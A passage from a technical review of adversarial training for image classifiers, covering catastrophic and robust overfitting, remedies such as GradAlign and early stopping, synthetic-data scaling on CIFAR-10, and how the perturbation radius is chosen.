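Training failed in the two runs where every coordinate ended at the full distance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also used plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness. With early stopping, it reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.6% reached with a random start.

But the length of the perturbations cannot be the whole explanation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the random start and dropped the clipping, which lets perturbations leave the ball and makes them longer. With a step of 8/255, the typical change would rise to 9.2/255. Robust accuracy still improved from 43.6% to 47.6%, and training worked up to a radius of 11/255. Adding more noise delays the failure further but does not prevent it, since even N-FGSM, a stronger noise-based method, collapses at larger radii, according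 to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024).

### Competing accounts of the cause

A very small network can also collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single convolutional layer of four filters at 10/255. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Removing that filter raised the average cosine between the gradient at an image and at a random point in its ball from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

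Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, attribute catastrophic overfitting to gradients concentrated in a few coordinates. A signed step moves every coordinate equally far, including the many with almost no gradient. If g is the gradient and d the number of coordinates, the cosine between the signed step and the gradient is ‖g‖₁/(√d ‖g‖₂). For a CIFAR-10 gradient spread evenly over only 100 of the 3,072 coordinates, it is 0.18. Most of the step's length is then in directions that don't change the loss under the linear approximation but can change it once the loss curves.

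Their remedy replaces the L-infinity step with one that gives less weight to small gradient coordinates when the gradient is concentrated. They support the account by showing that L2 training does not collapse, but this comparison also changes the size of the perturbation. They used an L2 radius of 32/255, and the corners of their L-infinity ball are about 14 times that distance from the image.

Another explanation is that the network learns to read the label from the perturbation. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label, so the perturbation can contain information about that label. In Kim and colleagues' collapsed networks, accuracy on test images was 84.5% without an attack and 95.1% under FGSM. When FGSM perturbed only the correctly classified images, accuracy was 84.4%. The attack therefore caused almost no errors and corrected about two thirds of the existing ones. *Unveiling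 the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares this to a backdoored model, which has learned to respond to a planted trigger. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) found that adding suitable features to the training images can also cause the collapse.

Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in a direction in which the training loss is nearly flat, so gradient descent does not bring them back. A running average of recent weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness.

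This explains why networks rarely recover, but Pan also found that the collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss. That is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, in which accuracy under the training attack doubled. Pan's use of strong label smoothing may explain part of the difference. It sets the target probability of the true class well below 1, so a network can become much more accurate without lowering its loss much.

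### Keeping the loss straight, or looking inside

Most remedies either keep the loss close to linear, so that one step remains accurate, or make the search examine more of the ball. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced, does the first. It adds a penalty of

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big),$$

where η is a random perturbation in the ball. In the example above, the gradient along the line points away from the image at k = 0 and back toward it at k = 1, so the penalty discourages exactly this bend. FGSM with GradAlign reached 47.6% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 28.9% at 16/255, compared with 50.0% and 33.2% for ten-step PGD training. It did not collapse even at 32/255. However, differentiating the gradients makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM.

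*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also encourages a nearly linear loss. Its plots around an image show an interval that the FGSM-trained network misclassifies, and no such interval for the linearised network.

Kim and colleagues instead adapt the step size to each image. They compute the FGSM direction, test a few evenly spaced points along it, and train on the first one that the network misclassifies. In the example, testing four points would reveal the error at 2/255, and the next update would correct it. The extra tests need only forward passes. With three test points, training did not collapse in 200 epochs and took 3.9 hours, compared with 11.1 for seven-step PGD. The method could still miss a misclassified interval narrower than the spacing between points.

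Lowering the radius equally for all images does not work as well. Kim and colleagues gave ordinary single-step training the same average perturbation size in every epoch, and it still collapsed. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) suggests that this happens because images with large gradients are the most likely to trigger the collapse, so its method gives those images shorter steps.

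Pan resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than eight points, which undoes the bend after it has begun. The underlying single-step method also penalises differences between the logits of clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four did with them. Mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%, the same as for multi-step PGD training with averaged weights, and training took roughly half as long. Resets do not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too.

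### Whether multi-step PGD can fail in the same way

Two-step PGD training can collapse. The table gives Andriushchenko and Flammarion's averages over five runs, with the length of each attack step.

| Data and radius | Two-step training | Ten-step training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.4% (steps of 4/255) | 50.0% (steps of 1.6/255) |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 9.9% (steps of 8/255) | 33.2% (steps of 3.2/255) |
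| SVHN, 8/255 | 47.3% (steps of 4/255) | 52.1% (steps of 1.6/255) |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 14.3% (steps of 6/255) | 38.3% (steps of 2.4/255) |

Only some runs collapsed, so the two low averages have large standard deviations, 14.0 and 13.3 points. Adding GradAlign prevented the collapse and raised the averages to 29.8% and 31.3%. *ZeroGrad* (2021) also reports that two-step training sometimes gives poor robustness on CIFAR-10 at 16/255.

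Step length seems to matter more than the number of steps. In the same study, plain FGSM training was reliable up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. Two-step training failed in the two settings where its steps exceeded these limits and worked in the other two. This would make sense if the search misses an error only when the boundary bends back within a single step. Four settings are too few to establish a rule, but ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 uses steps of 2/255, well below the 6/255 limit.

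None of the ten-step runs collapsed. At 8/255, Kim and colleagues found no distortion in networks trained with two or more PGD steps, though they checked only one line per image. No theorem rules out a collapse with many short steps. Late in a long run, PGD-trained networks also lose robustness on test images while staying robust on training images, but this is a different failure called robust overfitting.

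## Training to convergence on CIFAR-10: training images and test images come apart

By the end of a long PGD training run, the attack finds almost no misclassified inputs in the balls around training images. But in the later epochs, the decision boundary moves into the balls around more and more test images.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at a radius of 8/255, with ten PGD steps of 2/255. They divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, the network's test error under PGD reached its lowest value, 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on training images under the same attack kept falling.

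The network's error on unperturbed test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Subtracting this from its error under PGD attack gives the share of test images that it classified correctly but that PGD could make it misclassify, which rose from about 29% to 38%. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) found the same pattern in individual test images. Those that lost their robustness between the best and the last checkpoint were still classified correctly when unperturbed, so the boundary had moved closer to them without passing them.

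Rice and colleagues plot the robust training error but give no number for it. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained the same architecture against the same attack, without regularisers such as weight decay and data augmentation, and the network reached almost 100% accuracy under PGD on the training images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, also fitted the CIFAR-10 training set fully against PGD. As far as PGD can detect, the min-max promise therefore holds for nearly all training balls by the end of such a run. On test images, however, Schmidt and colleagues' network had only 47% accuracy under attack, about 50 points lower than on the training images.

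The late decline also occurs on other datasets. The table gives each network's test error at the checkpoint with the lowest error under PGD and at the end of training. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data and radius | Error under PGD, best | Error under PGD, end | Clean error, best | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
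| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

The ImageNet result is less clear. When Rice and colleagues continued training a network that others had released, its clean error also rose, by 13.5 points, so part of the increase in error under PGD is a general loss of accuracy and not just a loss of margin. The error under PGD also varied widely from epoch to epoch at the end.

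### A clear ball next to a cut one

Keeping the boundary out of a training ball protects very little of the space around that ball. Suppose a test image differs from a training image by 2/255 in every colour value. Their balls, each 16/255 wide, overlap by 14/16 of their width in each of the 3,072 dimensions, which is about 10<sup>−178</sup> of their volume. The test image's margin can be 2/255 smaller than the training image's, so the boundary would have to stay more than 10/255 from the training image to guarantee that it stays out of the test ball. The training attack covers only 8/255. Most test photographs differ from every training image by far more than 2/255, so the training balls guarantee nothing about them.

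Fitting a difficult training image can reduce the margins of nearby test images. In a two-dimensional example, each point is surrounded by a square of radius 1, and the boundary is the vertical line x = 2, with class A on the left and class B on the right. One B training point lies on the wrong side, at (0.9, 3), and the nearest A training points are at (0, 0) and (0, 6). A flexible network can correct the error by bending the boundary left around the B point's square, which extends from x = −0.1 to x = 1.9. The boundary then crosses none of the three training squares. But the margin of an A test point at (−0.5, 3) falls from 2.5 to at most 0.4, so the boundary now crosses its square, although the network still labels the point correctly.

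Networks have enough capacity to make many such bends. Dong, Xu and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images completely random labels. Ordinary PGD training failed to converge, but a variant called TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on these labels under PGD attack. TRADES minimises the clean loss plus a penalty on how much the prediction changes within the ball. PGD training also succeeded when it began with the clean loss and shifted gradually to the adversarial one. A network can therefore bend its boundary to fit almost any labelling of the training balls, including a random one that is no help in classifying test images.

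A gap between training and test margins can also appear with a flat boundary and no awkward points. Schmidt and colleagues analyse two classes centred at θ and −θ in d dimensions, with normally distributed noise in every coordinate. For example, let d be 10,000, let every coordinate of θ be 1 or −1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 5. Multiply each training example by its label, +1 or −1, and use the average as the weights of a linear classifier. The margin formula for linear classifiers then gives these typical L-infinity margins:

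| Number of training examples | Margin of a training point | Margin of a new point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.24 | 0.99 |

With one training example, the weights contain all of that example's noise, which greatly raises its own score. A new point has unrelated noise, so the noise in the weights adds almost nothing to its score on average, but it still increases the L1 norm by which the score is divided. At a radius of 0.5, the boundary does not cut the ball around the training example but cuts almost every test ball, although clean accuracy is above 99.9%. With 100 examples, most of the noise averages out, and nearly all test balls lie entirely on one side of the boundary.

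Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learning algorithm needs more data to withstand attack in this model. When the noise is proportional to d<sup>1/4</sup>, with a small enough constant, one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. Under attack, however, every algorithm has at most about 50% accuracy until it has on the order of ε²√d/ln d examples. In the proof, the attacker shifts each class by the centre estimated from the training data, which makes the two classes look the same to anyone who knows only that data.

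The extra examples are unnecessary in a second model, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, because a threshold at zero removes any perturbation smaller than 1. This may be why training and test accuracy under attack stay close on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white. Building thresholds into the first layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

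### Competing explanations of the late decline

A shortage of data explains why training and test robustness differ, but not why test robustness falls late in training. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several lines of research on this, including work on the stability of training and on the expressive power that robust classification requires. Experiments on CIFAR-10 have directly tested four other explanations.

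Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to the network memorising overconfident labels late in training. The usual label gives the true class a probability of 1 throughout the ball, even for an ambiguous image whose perturbed versions should be labelled with less confidence. In their experiments, robust overfitting did not occur at small radii, where such labels are more appropriate. Largely the same images were also hard for two networks trained from different random starts, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between their losses.

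They then trained a ResNet-18 with an added penalty when its predictions for an image departed from their running average. The penalty reduced the late drop in accuracy under PGD from 7.7 points to 1.0. All three results fit the hypothesis but do not rule out others. Other explanations also predict less overfitting at small radii, and agreement about which images are hard does not show that those images cause the decline.

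Removing images from the training set is a more direct test. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, ranked the training images by how often the network classified them correctly under attack during training. The lowest-ranked images looked ambiguous or matched their labels poorly. PGD training on the better half of CIFAR-10 produced almost no robust overfitting. On the whole dataset, the overfitting disappeared after they removed about 30% of the images, starting with the lowest-ranked, but persisted when they removed the same number at random. Because the number of images was the same, the difference is strong evidence that hard images contribute to the overfitting.

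Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, seem to find the opposite. They trained a ResNet-18 at 8/255 and discarded images according to their current loss. Discarding low-loss images from the start of training prevented robust overfitting, but discarding high-loss images from about epoch 100 did not. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became small only after epoch 100. Yu and colleagues argue that the attack has become too weak for these images, so training on them no longer improves robustness and eventually reduces it.

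The two removal experiments may still reflect the same process. An image whose loss becomes small only after epoch 100 was difficult for the network to fit earlier. Discarding it then stops the network from fitting it further. Discarding only the images with the largest losses leaves many moderately difficult ones for the network to fit later. If this is right, the damage comes from fitting difficult images late in training, as in the example of the bent boundary. Finding that the images whose losses become small late are also low in Dong, Liu and Shang's ranking would be good evidence for this explanation.

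Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that the network stops using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish a car from a cat or a horse, but they also raise the logit for "truck", which increases the loss because the label gives "truck" a probability of zero. Once the training loss is low, training can reduce it further by making the network rely on features that belong to cars alone, such as the shape of the roof. The network then has less evidence to use when an attack disturbs those features.

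Wei and colleagues computed how much each internal feature contributed to the correct logit on attacked test images, averaged these contributions by class, and compared the averages between classes. The similarity between classes increased until epoch 108, when robust test accuracy was highest, and was much lower by epoch 200. It changed little when they trained partly on another network's predictions instead of the usual labels, a method that also reduces robust overfitting.

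This shows that the loss of shared features accompanies the decline, but not that it causes the decline. Training on another network's predictions also makes the labels less confident, so the experiment does not distinguish the loss of shared features from memorisation as the cause. Wei and colleagues include memorisation in their account of late training.

### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to keep an earlier checkpoint of the network. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose the checkpoint with the lowest error on them under PGD. They compared this with several standard remedies for overfitting, all on a ResNet-18 at 8/255.

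| Remedy | Lowest test error under PGD | Final test error under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on the L1 norm of the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on the squared L2 norm of the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (masking a square of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (training on blends of two images) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 40.2% | 47.1% |

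For early stopping, the final error is that of the chosen checkpoint. (The paper gives the final error with the L2 penalty as both 55.2% and 51.4%, but 55.2% fits the reported increase of 8.8 points.) None of the other remedies had a lower final error than early stopping. Only the extra images lowered the best error by much, but they also made the error fluctuate by almost 10 points between epochs, so choosing the right checkpoint still mattered.

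Changing the learning-rate schedule or the network size did not remove the problem. Smoother schedules made the decline more gradual but the best checkpoint worse. Doubling the width of the wide residual network lowered its best error from 43.2% to 41.8% and its final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, but the final error was still seven points higher than the best.

Early stopping also accounts for some apparent progress in training methods. TRADES had a published error of 43.4% under a 20-step attack, well below the error of fully trained PGD networks. The TRADES code stops training one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to convergence, its error rose to 50.6%. Ordinary PGD training with early stopping had an error of 42.3% under the same 20-step attack, slightly lower than the published TRADES error.

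Many of the robust networks that people use and compare are checkpoints from well before convergence. In Rice and colleagues' runs with networks of different widths, the best checkpoint always had a higher robust training error than the final network. The decision boundary of an early-stopped network crosses the perturbation balls of more training images than the boundary after convergence, but of fewer test images. So a network that does better on the min-max objective on its training set can be less robust on new images.

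### Hundreds of millions of synthetic images

Adding training images reduces the gap more than the other remedies do, and image generators can supply almost any number of them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the following CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 in a copy from April 2026. The network in the last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

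| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues | none | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Xu and colleagues | 10 million synthetic | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best entry without extra images has 58.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, so extra images, larger networks and better training methods have together added more than 15 points. On 1,997 of the 10,000 test images, Bartoldson and colleagues' network classifies the original image correctly, but AutoAttack still finds an error within 8/255 of it. The boundary therefore cuts the balls around at least that many correctly classified images.

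No newer network has taken the lead. MeanSparse, a modification of the same network, has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification lowers this to 73.10%. The leaderboard has no entries from after 2024, and a July 2026 study that used its 98 robust CIFAR-10 models for this radius also found none.

Bartoldson and colleagues used eight networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, to measure how robustness depends on scale. They trained them on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and with few exceptions each network saw each image only once. This leaves little opportunity to memorise individual images. For a given quality of synthetic image, they model the test loss as

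$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Better synthetic images lower both B and E. The fitted formula also predicted the loss on images from two generators that they had not used in fitting it.

With good synthetic images, the formula implies that network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate. Earlier record-holding networks were too large for the number of images they were trained on. A network less than a third the size of the previous record-holder, trained on more images with the same computing budget, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.69% to 71.59%.

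The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors from 2024. This prediction extrapolates far beyond existing training runs, since training the leading network took only a little over 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The exact ceiling also depends on the assumed form of the equation.

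An experiment with people gave a similar ceiling. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the leading network misclassified. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of these invalid because too few of the four recognised the original class. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. If people labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

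The close agreement with the formula may be partly a coincidence, since only three people took part and the assumption about the other images is untested. But some of the remaining errors are on invalid images, so they are not failures of training. Without those images, the network's accuracy under attack is 79.49%.

### The cost in clean accuracy

The leading robust networks still make more errors on clean images than ordinary networks do. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compares the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy is 12.0 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.5%. The average gap falls to 7.6 points when they are compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The ten most robust models are on average only 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier.

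None of these differences isolates the effect of adversarial training, which would require training the same network on the same images with and without the attack. More than half of the matched CIFAR-10 comparisons use a related architecture because no figure was available for the exact one, although the average for exact matches is similar, at 7.9 points. Many robust models also had training images that their ordinary counterparts lacked. On RobustBench, Bartoldson and colleagues' network is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network in clean accuracy, but it is much larger and was trained on 300 million additional images.

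## The radius: distances between classes and balls that are too wide

The promise about the balls assumes that one boundary can avoid all of them and that every input in a ball should have the same label as its centre. Whether each assumption holds depends on the radius.

### Distances between differently labelled images

The balls around two differently labelled points overlap when the points are at most 2ε apart, as in the two-point example at ε = 1.1. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked whether such overlaps occur in real image datasets. For every training and test image, they measured the distance to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found. Restricted ImageNet is a nine-class subset of ImageNet.

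| Dataset | Radius ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ε. Yang and colleagues used a radius of only 0.1 for MNIST, but the classes are also far enough apart for the usual 0.3. Several MNIST experiments use 0.4, which is too large because at least two training images of different digits are less than 0.8 apart. The balls start to touch at a radius of 27/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN.

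The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few bad examples, including duplicate images with conflicting labels. No boundary can protect both copies of such an image at any radius. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, once labelled "one" and once "five", and another "five" lies very close to an image wrongly labelled "one". Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images to get the distance of 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, three images appear twice, once labelled "cat" and once "dog", and two more training images are very noisy.

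The separation depends little on the classes looking different. Two similar photographs are far apart in L-infinity distance if they differ strongly in a single colour value. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell only to 0.125, about twice the distance that a radius of 8/255 requires. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled image hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. This separation is why a network can fit random labels robustly, as Dong, Xu and colleagues found with TRADES.

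### What the separation guarantees

If the balls are disjoint, a classifier that gives each input the label of the closest training image doesn't cut any of them. In CIFAR-10, training images with different labels are at least 54 brightness levels apart. At a radius of 8/255, any input in a training ball is therefore at most 8 levels from the centre and at least 46 from every training image with another label.

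The worst-case loss can also be almost zero. If each class's logit is −100 times the distance to the nearest training image of that class, the logit margin is at least 100 × 38/255, or 14.9, throughout every training ball. The worst-case cross-entropy is then at most about 0.000003. Yang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for whole distributions. If the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct everywhere within r of every possible input, and its scores change at a limited rate.

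The theorem requires the separation to hold for every image that could occur, which can't be established from a dataset. The requirement fails if the class distributions overlap, and a larger sample of photographs might contain closer pairs of images from different classes. Yang and colleagues argue that such pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

To find out whether standard networks can represent such a boundary, they trained some with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained this way had 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack at radius 0.031. The same architecture and training objective without the test images gave 83.9% and 41.8%. Judging by this attack, the network is therefore large enough to keep its boundary out of nearly all the test balls, even if that boundary has to be complicated, as Kienitz and colleagues' work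 suggests. Training without the test images doesn't provide enough information about where the boundary should go.

At the usual radii, then, the shortfall on these datasets comes from failing to learn the boundary, and a better algorithm may not be enough to fix it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one requires exponentially more data. Yang and colleagues did find that dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised a TRADES network's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3%, but it did not help ordinary PGD training there.

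When balls from different classes overlap, the lowest achievable error is above zero. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, show how to calculate it for any finite dataset. They allow the classifier to randomise its answers and assign each image a number q, the lowest probability of a correct answer anywhere in its ball. If the balls of several images from different classes share a point, their q values can sum to at most 1. The best classifier maximises the average q under these constraints, and finding that maximum is a linear program.

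How large q can be depends on the shape of the ball. If three discs overlap in pairs but share no common point, each image can have q = 1/2. L-infinity balls that overlap in pairs always share a point, so three such images from different classes have an average q of at most 1/3. On benchmark datasets, Dai and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks fall well short of the optimum, with a much larger gap than in earlier two-class studies.

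### Changing the digit inside the ball

Balls can be too wide even when they are disjoint. The ball around a "three" may contain an image that people read as a "five", in which case a boundary outside the ball is in the wrong place. In the extreme case, a change of up to 0.5 per pixel can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which should have no digit label.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for such images in MNIST. They call an image an invariance adversarial example if the change to it alters the correct label but not the network's prediction. Their automated method starts from a test image and chooses a suitable target digit, such as a "seven" or "four" for a "one". It rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training images of that digit to find the closest match, then moves the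 test image toward it as far as the radius allows. The method uses no network, so the same images can be used to test any model.

One member of the team also edited 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor that kept each pixel's change within the radius. At a radius of 0.4, a person can dim an unwanted white stroke to 0.6 and raise the black pixels around it to 0.4, so the stroke nearly disappears. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

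| Radius | Label changed, automated | Label changed, by hand | Ordinary network agrees with people | PGD-trained network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% | 51% | 16% |

The last two columns cover only images whose label changed for most people. At radius 0.3, the radius used in its training, the PGD-trained network matched the human label on none of them. The exact percentages are uncertain because the automated method produced only 100 images per radius. But the success rates are lower bounds on the share of balls that contain another digit, since a better search could find more. So at the standard MNIST radius, the boundary should pass through about a quarter of the balls or more.

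A proof of robustness does not help with this problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with at least 87% verified accuracy at 0.4. It gave 96% of the automated examples their original labels, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the hand-edited images. The proof correctly showed that the boundary lay outside most of the balls, but people no longer gave every image in those balls the original label.

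Training does not reveal the mistake because the dataset contains few images like these. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so a network can use features that predict the label in the dataset but do not define the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an "eight" in MNIST, and a change of 0.4 per pixel does not affect that number.

In a simplified version of Tramèr and colleagues' model, the first coordinate is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the correct label. The second is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as the first in the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate is robust up to a radius of almost 1 and scores very well on the dataset. But changing the first coordinate by just over 0.5 reverses the correct label without changing the classifier's answer.

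Reducing the radius helps only partly. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people on the altered images fell as the radius grew. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 had lower agreement than an ordinary one. Rotating and shifting the training images before the attack improved agreement, but not to the level of the ordinary network.

### Is 8/255 too wide for photographs?

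For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people, close to the 27/255 at which the balls begin to touch. The usual radius of 8/255 is much smaller, but it can still be too large for some images. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 attacked images invalid, all within that distance of a test image. In preliminary experiments, they found that attacks during training can also create invalid images. The outer step then trains the network to give an image a label that no longer fits it.

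*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports similar evidence for CIFAR-100, where successful attacks at 8/255 "not infrequently" also changed what people saw. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from an audience choosing from a limited set of classes for two example images.

Other studies test whether people notice the change. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), participants compared pairs of images from 100 ImageNet classes and judged 7% of the pairs to be different at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) also found that people detect attacks far more easily at 8/255, and suggests that this radius may be too large. Visibility matters if the attacker has to escape notice, but the original label is still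 correct because visible noise does not change what the photograph shows.

### A separate radius for each image

If images differ in how much change they can tolerate, training could use a different radius for each. Ding and colleagues' method, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, takes each image's current margin as its radius. It minimises

$$\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\max\big(0,\;d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\big)\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_j),y_j\big),$$

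where d<sub>θ</sub> is the margin, d<sub>max</sub> a cap on the margins it tries to reach, and β a weight. Correctly classified images with margins below the cap contribute the amount still missing. Misclassified images contribute their ordinary loss.

The method estimates a margin by running PGD and then moving along the direction it found until the label changes. Training lowers the cross-entropy at that boundary point, which pushes the boundary away from the image if the point is the nearest one. Ding and colleagues also include the loss on the clean images, because without this term the loss became so flat around the images that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

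They compared the resulting CIFAR-10 networks with PGD-trained ones, combining direct attacks with attacks made for other networks. The table gives accuracy at several test radii.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% |
| PGD at 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 33.6% | 22.7% |
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% | 11.5% |
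| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 33.0% | 18.2% |

MMA training is much less sensitive to its cap than PGD training is to its radius. Raising the cap from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points, while doubling the PGD radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers it by 16. PGD training at a fixed radius of 24/255 failed, with 10.9% clean accuracy. The MMA network with the larger cap keeps most of the clean accuracy of the network trained with PGD at 8/255 and resists large perturbations better. But it is less accurate than that network against perturbations of 4/255, and less accurate against perturbations of 16/255 than the network trained with PGD at 16/255. The TRADES network, which Ding and colleagues downloaded rather than trained, does better than this MMA network at every radius up to 12/255.

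The method also drops the requirement that every image be classified correctly throughout a ball of fixed radius. An image with a small margin gets a small radius, and nothing requires its margin to reach 8/255 by the end of training. A loss of zero would put every margin at or above the cap. With a cap of 32/255, this is impossible on CIFAR-10, because some differently labelled training images are only 54/255 apart, which is less than twice the cap.

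A fixed radius doesn't ensure large margins either. Ding and colleagues estimated the L2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images during training. After PGD training at an L2 radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a cap of 3. PGD training had pushed some margins beyond 2.5 and left many others near zero. It was supposed to keep the boundary at least 2.5 away from these images, but that radius was too large for the network to handle.

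The chosen radius may also differ from the one at which the correct label changes. MMA training measures the distance to the network's own boundary, so an image can get a small radius because it is hard for the network to classify. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) adjusts the radius around 8/255 according to the network's confidence on each image relative to the others, and also softens the labels. This method, too, relies on the network's predictions rather than on what people see.

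### Choosing a radius that others can test

Ding and colleagues object that a fixed ε is arbitrary, and recent papers agree. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) calls the radii used in its field arbitrary choices for each dataset, and instead picks the radius at which attacks reach a target success rate. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) increases ε until a model's accuracy falls to a third of its accuracy on clean inputs.

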